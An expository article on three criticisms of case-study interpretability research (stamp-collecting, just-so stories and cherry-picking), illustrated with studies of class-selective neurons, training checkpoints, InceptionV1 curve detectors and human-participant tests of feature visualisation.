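# Stamp-collecting, just-so story and cherry-picking critiques of case-study interpretability

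## Case studies of neural networks and three charges against them

Interpretability research tries to explain how an artificial neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but training produces the network's inner workings, which consist of millions or billions of unlabelled numerical settings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, one branch of the field, try to find out which parts of a network do what and how those parts together cause a given behaviour.

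Much of what interpretability researchers know comes from case studies. A case study is a detailed analysis of one component, circuit or behaviour in one network, and it usually ends with an explanation in words, such as "this neuron responds to curves". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes early examples from 2015 and 2016, when researchers went through the neurons of language-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In 2020 the online journal Distill opened a series for such work, called the Circuits thread. Its organisers thought the natural unit of publication was a short paper on a single circuit or a small family of features, and they labelled the series early-stage exploratory research.

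Critics of neural network case studies say that researchers collect facts without building a theory (stamp collecting), fit explanations to results they already know (just-so stories), and show the best examples without saying how many others there were (cherry-picking). People often conflate these three complaints, but the first is about accumulation, the second about testing and the third about sampling, and evidence that answers one may not answer the other two.

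### What researchers look at, and how

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation, which changes with the network's input and forms part of the next layer's input.

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to these lists in two steps. First, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. Then a block of neurons works on each position separately. Barez and colleagues explain that the network's state at any layer is therefore the sum of the starting values and the contributions of every head and every block of neurons so far. This is why it makes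 sense to ask what a single head contributed.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a picture containing a curve or a sentence being in French. Researchers also use the word for the internal part that represents the property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) urges them to keep the two meanings apart, because "what does the model represent?" and "where does it represent it?" are different research questions. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but often no single neuron does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features in directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' activations. A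 circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task.

The simplest way to find out what a neuron does is to collect its top-activating examples. The researcher runs a large set of inputs through the network and looks at those that activate the neuron most. If the first twenty images all show dogs' snouts, the neuron gets the name "dog snouts". Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out three assumptions behind such a name: that the images represent the neuron's behaviour as a whole, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that what holds for this neuron holds for the network. The first assumption can fail badly when a program constructs the ideal input instead of picking it from a collection. They give Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to visual noise. The program may produce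 a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates the neuron most.

Top-activating examples show only a correlation. To find causes, researchers intervene. In an ablation they remove a component's activity, or overwrite it with zero or with its average, and see what changes in the output. Activation patching is more selective, because it overwrites activity in one run with activity from another. Suppose a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and its score for "Paris" exceeds its score for "Rome" by 5 points. The researcher runs the sentence again, but replaces the output of one attention head with what that head produced on "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the gap falls from 5 to 1, the patch had an effect of 4, and the head evidently carries much of the information about which building the sentence mentions. If the gap stays at 5, the head contributes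 nothing that this comparison can detect. (The numbers are invented; the subtraction is the standard measure.)

The same tools apply to whole circuits. Ablating a circuit shows whether the behaviour needs it. Overwriting everything outside the circuit shows whether it is sufficient, and its faithfulness is how closely the result matches the full network. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. A circuit therefore nearly always leaves part of the behaviour unexplained, and a case study may not mention this.

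Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of interpreting a neural network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. Most of the dispute over case studies is about researchers who describe the parts but don't check their descriptions.

### Stamp collecting

Almost everyone credits the remark "All science is either physics or stamp collecting" to Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, but the evidence is second-hand and the line may not be his. The reference site Today in Science History lists no primary source; the earliest trace is in J. D. Bernal's *The Social Function of Science*, published in 1939, two years after Rutherford's death, which reports the idea without quotation marks. J. B. Birks printed the familiar wording in a 1962 book on Rutherford, also without a citation. Quote Investigator's *Quote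 Origin* (2015) adds a 1952 article from New Zealand that attributes the line to an unnamed person overheard after one of Rutherford's lectures.

Critics who call case studies of neural networks stamp-collecting accept that the findings are true but object that they don't build into general knowledge. In their view, knowing that one neuron responds to curves and that one attention head copies names doesn't help anyone predict what the next neuron does, or what the same training procedure will produce next time. The term "stamp-collecting" is used mostly in conversation, and published versions of the criticism are milder. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that each case needs its own interpretation and that transferring knowledge between models could speed up the work considerably. Barez and colleagues want the field to mature from "a collection of promising techniques into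 a cumulative scientific discipline".

Theorists have also made a version of this charge that is not hostile. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cast mechanistic interpretability as the biology of neural networks and propose a "learning mechanics" as the physics. They want this mechanics to start from first principles, make quantitative statements and predict the results of simple, repeatable measurements. They expect the two disciplines to help each other, but they still assign the general laws to learning mechanics and the case studies to interpretability, roughly the same division as in the old joke.

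The standard reply is that collecting comes first. Chad Orzel, a physicist writing for the American Physical Society, argues that the other sciences began by collecting huge numbers of "stamps", since some patterns become visible only in a very large collection. His best example is Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. This is a fair defence of collecting in general, but plenty of collections never lead to a theory, and the argument doesn't show whether a given collection will.

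If different neural networks develop similar internals, a finding about one is already a modest generalisation. Barez and colleagues see support for a weak form of this idea, in which similar algorithms and patterns recur across models. The stronger form, in which internal representations converge, rests mainly on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. Barez and colleagues add that if only the weak form holds, even a complete account of one model may not apply to another.

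### Just-so stories

Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902) explain to children how the camel got its hump and how the elephant got its trunk. Scientists soon took up the title as an insult. Lancelot Hogben compared Lamarck's theory of evolution with Kipling's elephant in 1918, and the anthropologist Earnest Hooton used the phrase against a theory of primate descent in 1935, according to NCSE's *Just-So Stories* by Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whom many people credit with coining the insult, first used it in 1977.

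Gould made the complaint most fully two years later, though without using the phrase, in a paper with the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked what they called the adaptationist programme, the habit of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each as something natural selection designed for a purpose. Spandrels are the tapering triangles left over where a dome rests on rounded arches. The arches of St Mark's in Venice made spandrels unavoidable, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted them for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin objected that biologists treated adaptive explanations in a way that made them impossible to refute. When one story failed, biologists replaced it with another of the same kind, and many treated plausibility as sufficient proof. Gould and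 Lewontin did not claim that adaptive explanations are always wrong.

Gould and Lewontin's example was a study of mountain bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice after, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser extent, their own mates, most fiercely the first time. Barash explained that a male has much more reason to fear a rival before the eggs are laid than afterwards. But by the second test the males had already seen the dummy and may just have recognised it. Barash could have separated the two explanations by showing some males the dummy for the first time after laying, but he did not. Another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found no such aggression towards mates at any stage. They suggested that replacement females might be scarcer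 in their species, and said both results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory was "that cannot fail in careful study".

It is easy to make the same mistake with a neuron. A researcher sees snouts in the top images and labels the neuron a "dog detector". Fur, lawns, or the way people frame photographs of their pets would also account for those images. As in the bluebird case, the researcher can test these alternatives, here by showing the network a hairless dog indoors and a fur coat. The researcher may then ablate the neuron. If the network gets worse at recognizing dogs, the explanation gains support. If nothing changes, the researcher can say that other neurons took over, which is sometimes true because networks often have redundant pathways. But unless the researcher identifies those neurons and tests them too, the result should count against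 the explanation.

Leavitt and Morcos improve one claim over four versions. The first, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, is too vague to be wrong. The second, "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons", can be wrong, but finding some proves little. The third predicts that ablating such neurons will lower accuracy. The fourth predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons, in which case removing those directions should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

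Six years on, opinions of the field's progress are mixed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal and mechanistic work produces weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses, an improvement on the intuition-building that Leavitt and Morcos criticised. It adds that a properly falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success, and that many current interpretations lack these. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues more bluntly that a single claim that some head or circuit performs some task does not let a sceptical reader distinguish a mechanism from a story fitted to noise. It proposes setting a numerical pass mark before the analysis.

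### Cherry-picking

The third charge, cherry-picking, arises in every empirical science. Leavitt and Morcos warned that judging pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can lead researchers to see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list cherry-picking among the field's problems. They write that published results often come from carefully selected examples, a narrow range of inputs or tasks on which the method does well. They add that papers may leave out failures and any figure for coverage, the share of the network or behaviour that the explanation accounts for.

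Showing only the best examples can mislead readers even if few neurons look coherent by accident. InceptionV1, the image classifier at the centre of the Circuits thread, has around 10,000 neurons. If 1% of the neurons in a network that size looked coherent by accident, there would be about 100 of them, give or take 20. Their top images would share something a person can name, but the neurons wouldn't track it. A researcher who ranked all 10,000 neurons by how tidy their top images look and printed the best ten in a figure would have enough accidents to fill about ten such figures.

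In a second hypothetical network, 6,000 neurons each respond to one nameable thing. A figure showing the ten best neurons would look the same for both networks, so readers can't infer anything from it about the other 9,990. Ten randomly chosen neurons would be far more informative and no harder to print. The chance that two or more of them would be coherent is about 0.4% in the first network, while in the second the expected number is six.

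A full count also helps if there is a baseline to compare it with. If 300 of 10,000 neurons look coherent when chance would produce 100, some of the coherence is real, but roughly a third of the 300 are still flukes, and their pictures don't show which. The 1% chance rate is an assumption. A real study has to measure it, for example on a network with random weights, and it could be much higher when human judges are keen to see patterns.

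The ten neurons in the figure still have value. Someone who claims only that curve-detecting neurons exist needs just one real example, which they can confirm with new images and interventions. The problem arises when readers or authors treat the ten as representative of the whole network.

### What to ask of a case study

A researcher may cherry-pick a beautiful neuron out of thousands and still give an explanation of it that passes every test anyone devises. That explanation is sound as long as nobody generalises from it. A team that labels every neuron in a layer from the images that activate it most avoids cherry-picking, but if it never checks the labels, it may have written several thousand just-so stories. A study could also thoroughly test its descriptions of a random sample of neurons and still be stamp-collecting, if nobody learns anything from it about the next neuron or the next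 network. More testing would not fix that, just as a larger sample would not have fixed the unchecked labels.

So a reader has to ask three questions about each finding. The first is how the researchers selected it, including how many neurons, prompts or behaviours they looked at before this one and what happened with the others. Published papers often omit this, and then the finding can't support a claim about the network beyond the case studied. The second is what result could have refuted the explanation, and whether anyone looked for that result, preferably on inputs that hadn't suggested the explanation. The third is what the finding led to, such as whether it helped anyone predict something about another component or model, or change a network's behaviour on purpose. This question usually takes years to answer, and the answer often comes from people who didn't work on the original study.

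## Class-selective neurons and the just-so charge

Many vision networks contain neurons that respond strongly to one kind of image and weakly to others, and researchers have often treated these neurons as evidence of what a network relies on. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs, without object labels, to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, art gallery or bookstore. To identify what a neuron responded to, the team took the 60 images that activated it most, cut out the parts it responded to, and asked crowd workers to write down what the images had in common and mark any that did not fit. Of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each of those six responding to a different sort of lamp.

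The study is fairly safe from the charge of cherry-picking, because Zhou and colleagues labelled whole layers and reported that 115 of those 256 neurons did not detect objects. They also had evidence that the network used objects to recognise scenes. They removed pieces of each photograph one at a time, always taking the piece that mattered least to the network's score for the right scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was among the last pieces left in 87% of bedroom pictures, so the network relies on beds to recognise bedrooms. But the team had not removed the neuron that crowd workers labelled "bed", so the study does not show whether the network uses that neuron to recognise bedrooms.

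### Removing selective neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did remove neurons. They first needed a number for how selective a neuron is, and adapted one from neuroscience:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average activation on the class it responds to most, and b is its average activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 2/4, or 0.5. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. A low score doesn't mean that a neuron carries no class information, because a neuron that carries a little information about every class also gets a low score. The index also doesn't measure how strongly a neuron responds, so one that averages 0.03 on dogs and 0.01 elsewhere still scores 0.5.

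If a network relies mainly on its class-selective neurons, removing them should raise its error the most. Morcos and colleagues set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the error rose on images the network had not trained on. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in error was 0.095, where 1 would mean that removing a more selective neuron always raised the error more and 0 would mean no relation. In an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relation. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, selective neurons were not especially important either. Morcos and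 colleagues concluded that methods which explain a network through its highly selective neurons "may be misleading".

They cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes and could not tell whether the result held for features. This matters for the scene network, which sorts pictures into bedrooms and galleries. A bed is a feature in that network, and there is no class called "bed".

Bolei Zhou and Antonio Torralba, who had both worked on the scene study, replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They agreed that removing one neuron barely changes overall accuracy, but they also looked at each class separately. When they removed a bed neuron from a network that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms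 by 15. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A 50-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by less than 0.14 points, so the average can barely change even when the effect on one class is very large.

Anyone who picks the worst-hit of 365 classes will find some damage by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test on random directions, each a mixture of all the neurons in the layer, and found less damage to the worst-hit classes. They also trained a simple classifier on neurons from three networks to predict, from a neuron's selectivity, which class its removal would hurt most. On two other networks, it was right about 38% of the time, far better than chance with 365 classes but still wrong for most neurons.

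More recent work also finds that the damage depends on which neurons researchers remove. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes an audio network in which 26 neurons respond to both classical music and jazz. Silencing them affected how well the network recognised those genres, while silencing random neurons had no effect. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) identifies neurons in the small language model Pythia-160M that have a close match in another model, GPT-2. Removing these 2,672 neurons, about 7% of the total, worsened the model's predictions much more than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers did. Some neurons therefore matter more than others, but class selectivity is a poor guide to which ones matter to the network as a whole.

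### Training without selectivity

Ablation has a limit that no choice of measure removes. It takes a neuron out of a network that developed with the neuron in place, and redundancy may mask the effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, got round this by training new networks under pressure to be more or less selective. They added the average selectivity of the network's neurons to the quantity that training minimises:

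loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

With a negative α, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive α has the opposite effect. They trained 20 networks at each setting and exempted the output layer, which has to be selective because it outputs the class.

On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary networks had an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.6% of test images correctly. A moderate penalty on selectivity lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as in ordinary networks. On a ten-class task, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity twentyfold while losing about 2 points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, and at the highest, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

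A network might avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons into directions across many neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the mixtures of neurons with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalised networks really had become less selective.

This is good evidence that image classification doesn't require class-selective neurons. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary network, which was trained without the penalty and may well use the selective neurons it has. For example, the network with the bed neuron recognised far fewer youth hostels after that neuron was removed, even though other networks might work without one.

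### Grading the hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos drew on these results in their call for falsifiable hypotheses. They graded four versions of the claim about feature-selective neurons as very weak, weak (such neurons exist), average (removing them lowers accuracy) and strong (which also predicts the images on which accuracy will fall and includes a rival hypothesis). One fault of the weak version is that it doesn't specify how many such neurons to expect by chance.

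By this scale, the 2014 discovery of object detectors supports a weak hypothesis, and Morcos and colleagues tested an average one, using classes instead of features. Zhou and colleagues came closer to the strong version in 2018 when they asked which classes would lose accuracy if a neuron were removed. But the strong version compares single neurons with directions tuned to the same feature, and Zhou and colleagues used random directions, which are much easier to outperform.

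Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition but test it, and to be most suspicious when an explanation feels most satisfying ("question their 'wow'"). Their other cautionary example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's learned settings with random ones in 2018, many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. Such a map can't explain what the network learned, even if it looks convincing.

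Interventions alone don't guarantee a strong hypothesis. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* lists ways newer causal claims still fall short: changing a feature often alters several behaviours at once, the same change has different effects on similar inputs, and several features may influence one behaviour with no principled way to choose between them.

### Saphra's argument from training history

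Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, thinks many just-so stories arise because researchers look only at the finished network. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, begins with Europeans who believed for centuries that a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. Only the history of how cuckoos came to behave this way shows that the host is being tricked. Saphra counts selective neurons among the patterns that invite such stories. A pattern in a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a use, like much of our DNA.

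She expects leftovers in neural networks because networks behave so differently early and late in training. Language models at first do little more than predict from the last few words, and pick up grammar later. She thinks interventions on the finished network help, but can be too narrow to catch how features interact. They also put the network into states that never occurred in training, where odd behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. So she asks researchers to repeat their analysis on checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save during training. Checkpoints are public for several language models, and the extra work is small.

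One of Saphra's examples is the finding that words close together in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar representations inside a language model. This might mean that the model has learned grammar, or only that words such as "football" and "match" often occur together. She finds the grammatical reading more credible for some models because, during training, they learn links between nearby words first and then learn longer links more easily when they can build them from familiar short phrases.

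Another comes from a paper Saphra co-authored, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). The team fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the output layer. One task was to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same. Some of the resulting models detected when a change of word order changed the meaning ("Is a dog bigger than a cat?", "Is a cat bigger than a dog?"), and others largely did not. The models also fell into clusters. Averaging the weights of two models from one cluster gave a model that worked about as well, but averaging across clusters usually gave a worse one.

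Juneja and colleagues suspected that training had trapped some runs in the worse cluster. The finished models could not confirm this, because they would have looked the same if the cluster were an early stage that every run eventually leaves. The team therefore examined the checkpoints. Models near the middle of either cluster moved further into it as training continued, while some near the edge of the worse cluster drifted towards the better one, so only some of the runs in the worse cluster were trapped and the rest were leaving it slowly.

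Saphra makes two concessions. The first is that "Causal claims require interventions!", because watching bacteria is no substitute for exposing them to an antibiotic. The second is that some claims don't require knowing a network's training history. A researcher can establish from a trained network that a neuron activates when a certain property is present, just as people knew without any theory of evolution that eyes see, hearts pump blood and, she adds, "brains are refrigerators". The last example is a joke about a mistake ancient anatomists made, and it suggests that a purpose can look obvious and still be wrong.

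### Does its origin show what a neuron does now?

Checkpoints could settle the BERT dispute because the claim was about training itself. Selective neurons are a harder test because the question is what they do in the finished network. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, followed ten copies of a 50-layer network through 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training images, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block of layers.

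At various epochs, Ranadive and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from removing neurons in random order. In the early and middle layers, removing selective neurons did more damage near the start of training than later, but removing random neurons did even more at every stage. In the last block, the selective neurons mattered more throughout. The team then trained networks with a strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. Networks penalized from the beginning ended up clearly less accurate, but those penalized only after the first epoch were about as accurate as ordinary ones. The team concluded that the selective neurons in those layers are a vestige of a brief period when the network needed them.

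The penalty experiment is the stronger evidence for that early need, but it is not conclusive. At the weakest setting, the timing of the penalty made no difference, and a severe penalty on a network that has barely started training could harm it in other ways. It is still unknown why the network should need selective neurons so early.

The verdict that selective neurons in early layers are a "vestige" rests less on the checkpoints than the word suggests. Five years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had found by ablating finished networks that these neurons matter relatively little. The checkpoints added a possible reason why they exist. Selective neurons in the last block appeared in the same first epoch, yet the finished network still depends on them, and it took ablation to establish that. Ranadive and colleagues also measured damage as accuracy over all classes, the measure that had hidden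 the bed neuron's importance. Removing many neurons one after another makes damage to separate classes more likely to add up and show, but only figures for each class could rule out that the finished network still uses some of the early-layer neurons.

We can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a side effect has no use, when it can acquire one. The spandrels of St Mark's are a side effect of building the arches, but they are used to display mosaics.

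Checkpoints are better at refuting stories than at confirming them. If a researcher claims that a neuron gave a network some ability, but checkpoints show that the network had the ability long before the neuron formed, the claim is wrong, although the network may have since come to rely on the neuron for it. Training history may also reveal what a family of networks has in common, which is why *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls for a science of AI that studies training as well as finished models. But researchers still have to intervene on a network to learn what a neuron contributes to it now.

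## Curve detectors and the cherry-picking charge

Zhou and colleagues labelled whole layers of their scene network, whereas the Circuits researchers spent months on ten neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the Circuits thread in *Zoom In* with three claims: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that the weights between features form circuits people can read, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks. They called the claims speculative and compared them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

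Their first example was a family of neurons in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, in one orientation. Most researchers agree that networks detect edges, and many doubt that single neurons detect ears or cars, so curves lie between the accepted cases and the disputed ones. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) add in *Curve Detectors* that curves are easy to draw and that these neurons are only a few layers from the input.

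### The evidence for the curve neurons

Some of the evidence is visual. In feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels to raise a chosen neuron's activation. For the curve neurons the result is always a curve, even when the team sets the program to produce varied images. The photographs that activate the neurons most also contain curves, but those curves could be coincidental. Many of the top photographs for one neuron, 3b:379, show clocks. The team therefore worked out how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed to the activation, and found that the contributions came from curved outlines.

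Top photographs also leave out the weaker responses, so Nick Cammarata hand-sorted more than 800 images drawn from across the full range of 3b:379's activations, without seeing the activations. Images that strongly activated the neuron reliably contained curves. But *Curve Detectors* also reports that the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and that most curves in the data probably produce a weak response or none. The team then calculated what share of the neuron's average activation comes from curves. This measure gives more weight to strong responses. A response of 500 on 1% of images adds 5 to the average, while a response of 20 on 10% of images adds only 2. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the average activation.

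The team attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noise. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and tracing the contributions revealed faint curves that the labelling had missed in some images. This explanation may be right, but it is a little like a just-so story, because the labels were supposed to test the neuron and the team trusted the neuron over the labels where they disagreed. Having a second person label the same images would have helped.

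Drawings gave a cleaner test, because the team could choose each curve's radius and orientation and leave out the clocks. Some plain drawn curves raised the activation as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Corners had a weaker effect, which grew as the team rounded them into arcs, and colour made little difference. When the team rotated photographs, each neuron's response faded as its neighbour's rose. One weakness the drawings exposed was that barely visible changes to a curve sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

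The rest of the evidence comes from the weights. A neuron in mixed3b receives input from each neuron in the layer before it through a grid of weights, five by five in this case, with one weight for each nearby position. If a weight is positive, activity at that position raises the later neuron's activation, and if it is negative, activity there lowers it. The earlier layer already contains simpler curve neurons. Where a simpler neuron and a mixed3b neuron share an orientation, Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron in effect adds up short pieces of curve along an arc. Where the orientations are opposed, the weights along the arc are negative. The whole pattern turns as the orientation changes. (The published grids are slightly simplified. They merge two steps of the calculation and skip an operation between them that turns negative values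 into zeros.)

Olah and colleagues argue that such an account is falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further and built a replacement circuit, setting some 50,000 weights by hand from their description of the algorithm instead of copying them from InceptionV1. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals do across a range of radii and orientations. If the description had left out something essential, the replacement should have failed. However, it handled colours and textures less well than the originals, and a comparison on drawn curves can't show whether the original neurons also respond to things that weren't drawn.

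The ten neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, which the team partly explained by other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports curve-detecting features in those gaps, found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. The finding is a modest answer to the stamp-collecting charge, since later researchers used the idea of a complete family to decide where to look. It also means that the ten neurons were not the whole family. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several other vision networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but they called their evidence for similarity across networks anecdotal.

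### What the critics object to

Critics of the Circuits thread largely accept that the work on curve detectors is thorough enough to leave little doubt about how these neurons function. They object to how researchers chose and presented examples, and to what readers may infer about the thousands of other neurons in the network.

The cover of *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 Distill article by Olah and two colleagues, shows images that anyone could describe. OpenAI Microscope, a public website, displays visualisations for whole layers of several vision networks, and many of those from deep layers are hard to describe. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the murky examples that critics reproduce come from Inception-v4, a later network. Critics object to arguing from one selected example to the next without counting the rest, not to using an attractive cover, which helps readers grasp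 the idea quickly.

Circuits leave even more room for selection than neurons do. Two layers of 250 and 500 neurons have 125,000 pairs between them. If the weights of one pair in 1,000 looked meaningful by chance, a researcher could find 125 such pairs, and larger groups of neurons would offer many more. Statisticians handle this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of hypotheses grows. *Zoom In* makes no such correction and does not report how many groups of neurons the team considered. This hardly matters for the curve circuit, because a replacement built from an accidental pattern would not have worked. It matters more for the essay's circuit for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which the team had not yet tested by editing its weights.

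Critics also ask why researchers picked these tasks. Looking at many behaviours and writing up the one that came out clean is close to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The curve team gave reasons for its choice, but most were reasons why curves would be easy to study. A person can work out how to detect a curve without looking inside a network, and then search the weights for that method, but people mostly use neural networks for problems where nobody can write down the method beforehand.

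Olah and colleagues have one good counterexample in neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. Nobody on the team had expected these neurons, and they were confusing until the researchers realised that they help to find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. The essay also reports awkward cases, including a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. But Olah and colleagues also wrote that thousands of hours of study had convinced them that the typical neuron, or direction, is understandable. This is a claim about proportions, but they gave no figure, and numerical estimates came years later.

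### Experiments with human participants

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether selection makes neurons look easier to understand than they are. They showed ten participants nine images that strongly activate a feature map in InceptionV1 (one neuron applied at every position in the image) and nine that activate it weakly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were right 82% of the time when the reference images were feature visualisations. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered several seconds faster.

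The group also compared neurons selected for being interpretable, mostly from the 2017 article, with random ones. People did slightly better on the selected neurons, but the difference could be due to chance, and Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking is a minor problem. But ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and with accuracy at 92%, there was little room for improvement on the selected neurons. The researchers were often surprised that participants got the answer right and couldn't say how participants had done it.

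A defender of feature visualisation could reply that photographs show only correlations. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, whereas a constructed image should contain only what drives the neuron. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowd workers. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron, made two copies and covered a different part of each with a plain square. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images, about 68% with visualisations, and 66–67% with photographs or other alternatives. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is easier to see, which requires no knowledge of the neuron, scored 63%.

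The two lead researchers also took the test and beat the crowd workers by only 1 to 6 points, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores. The squares had a fixed size and may have covered too much or too little of the part that mattered, so a finer test might show a larger benefit. In this test, people who had seen the visualisations predicted the effect of an intervention only a little better than people who had seen nothing.

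Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, returned to the simpler task with 767 randomly chosen neurons from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, although some had been trained on hundreds of times as many images. Testing every neuron in InceptionV1 this way would cost about $25,000, which is a lot for a small group but not for a large laboratory.

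In the earlier questions, the two photographs were the ones that activated the neuron most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by using photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were visualisations. Neurons that people had found easy in the original task did not always stay easy.

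Researchers can therefore cherry-pick images as well as neurons. Choosing neurons at random doesn't help if researchers describe each one using only the few images that activate it most. People who have studied those images still can't predict how the neuron responds to slightly less extreme ones. Cammarata's 800 labelled images covered one neuron's whole range of activations, so they were a better basis for describing it.

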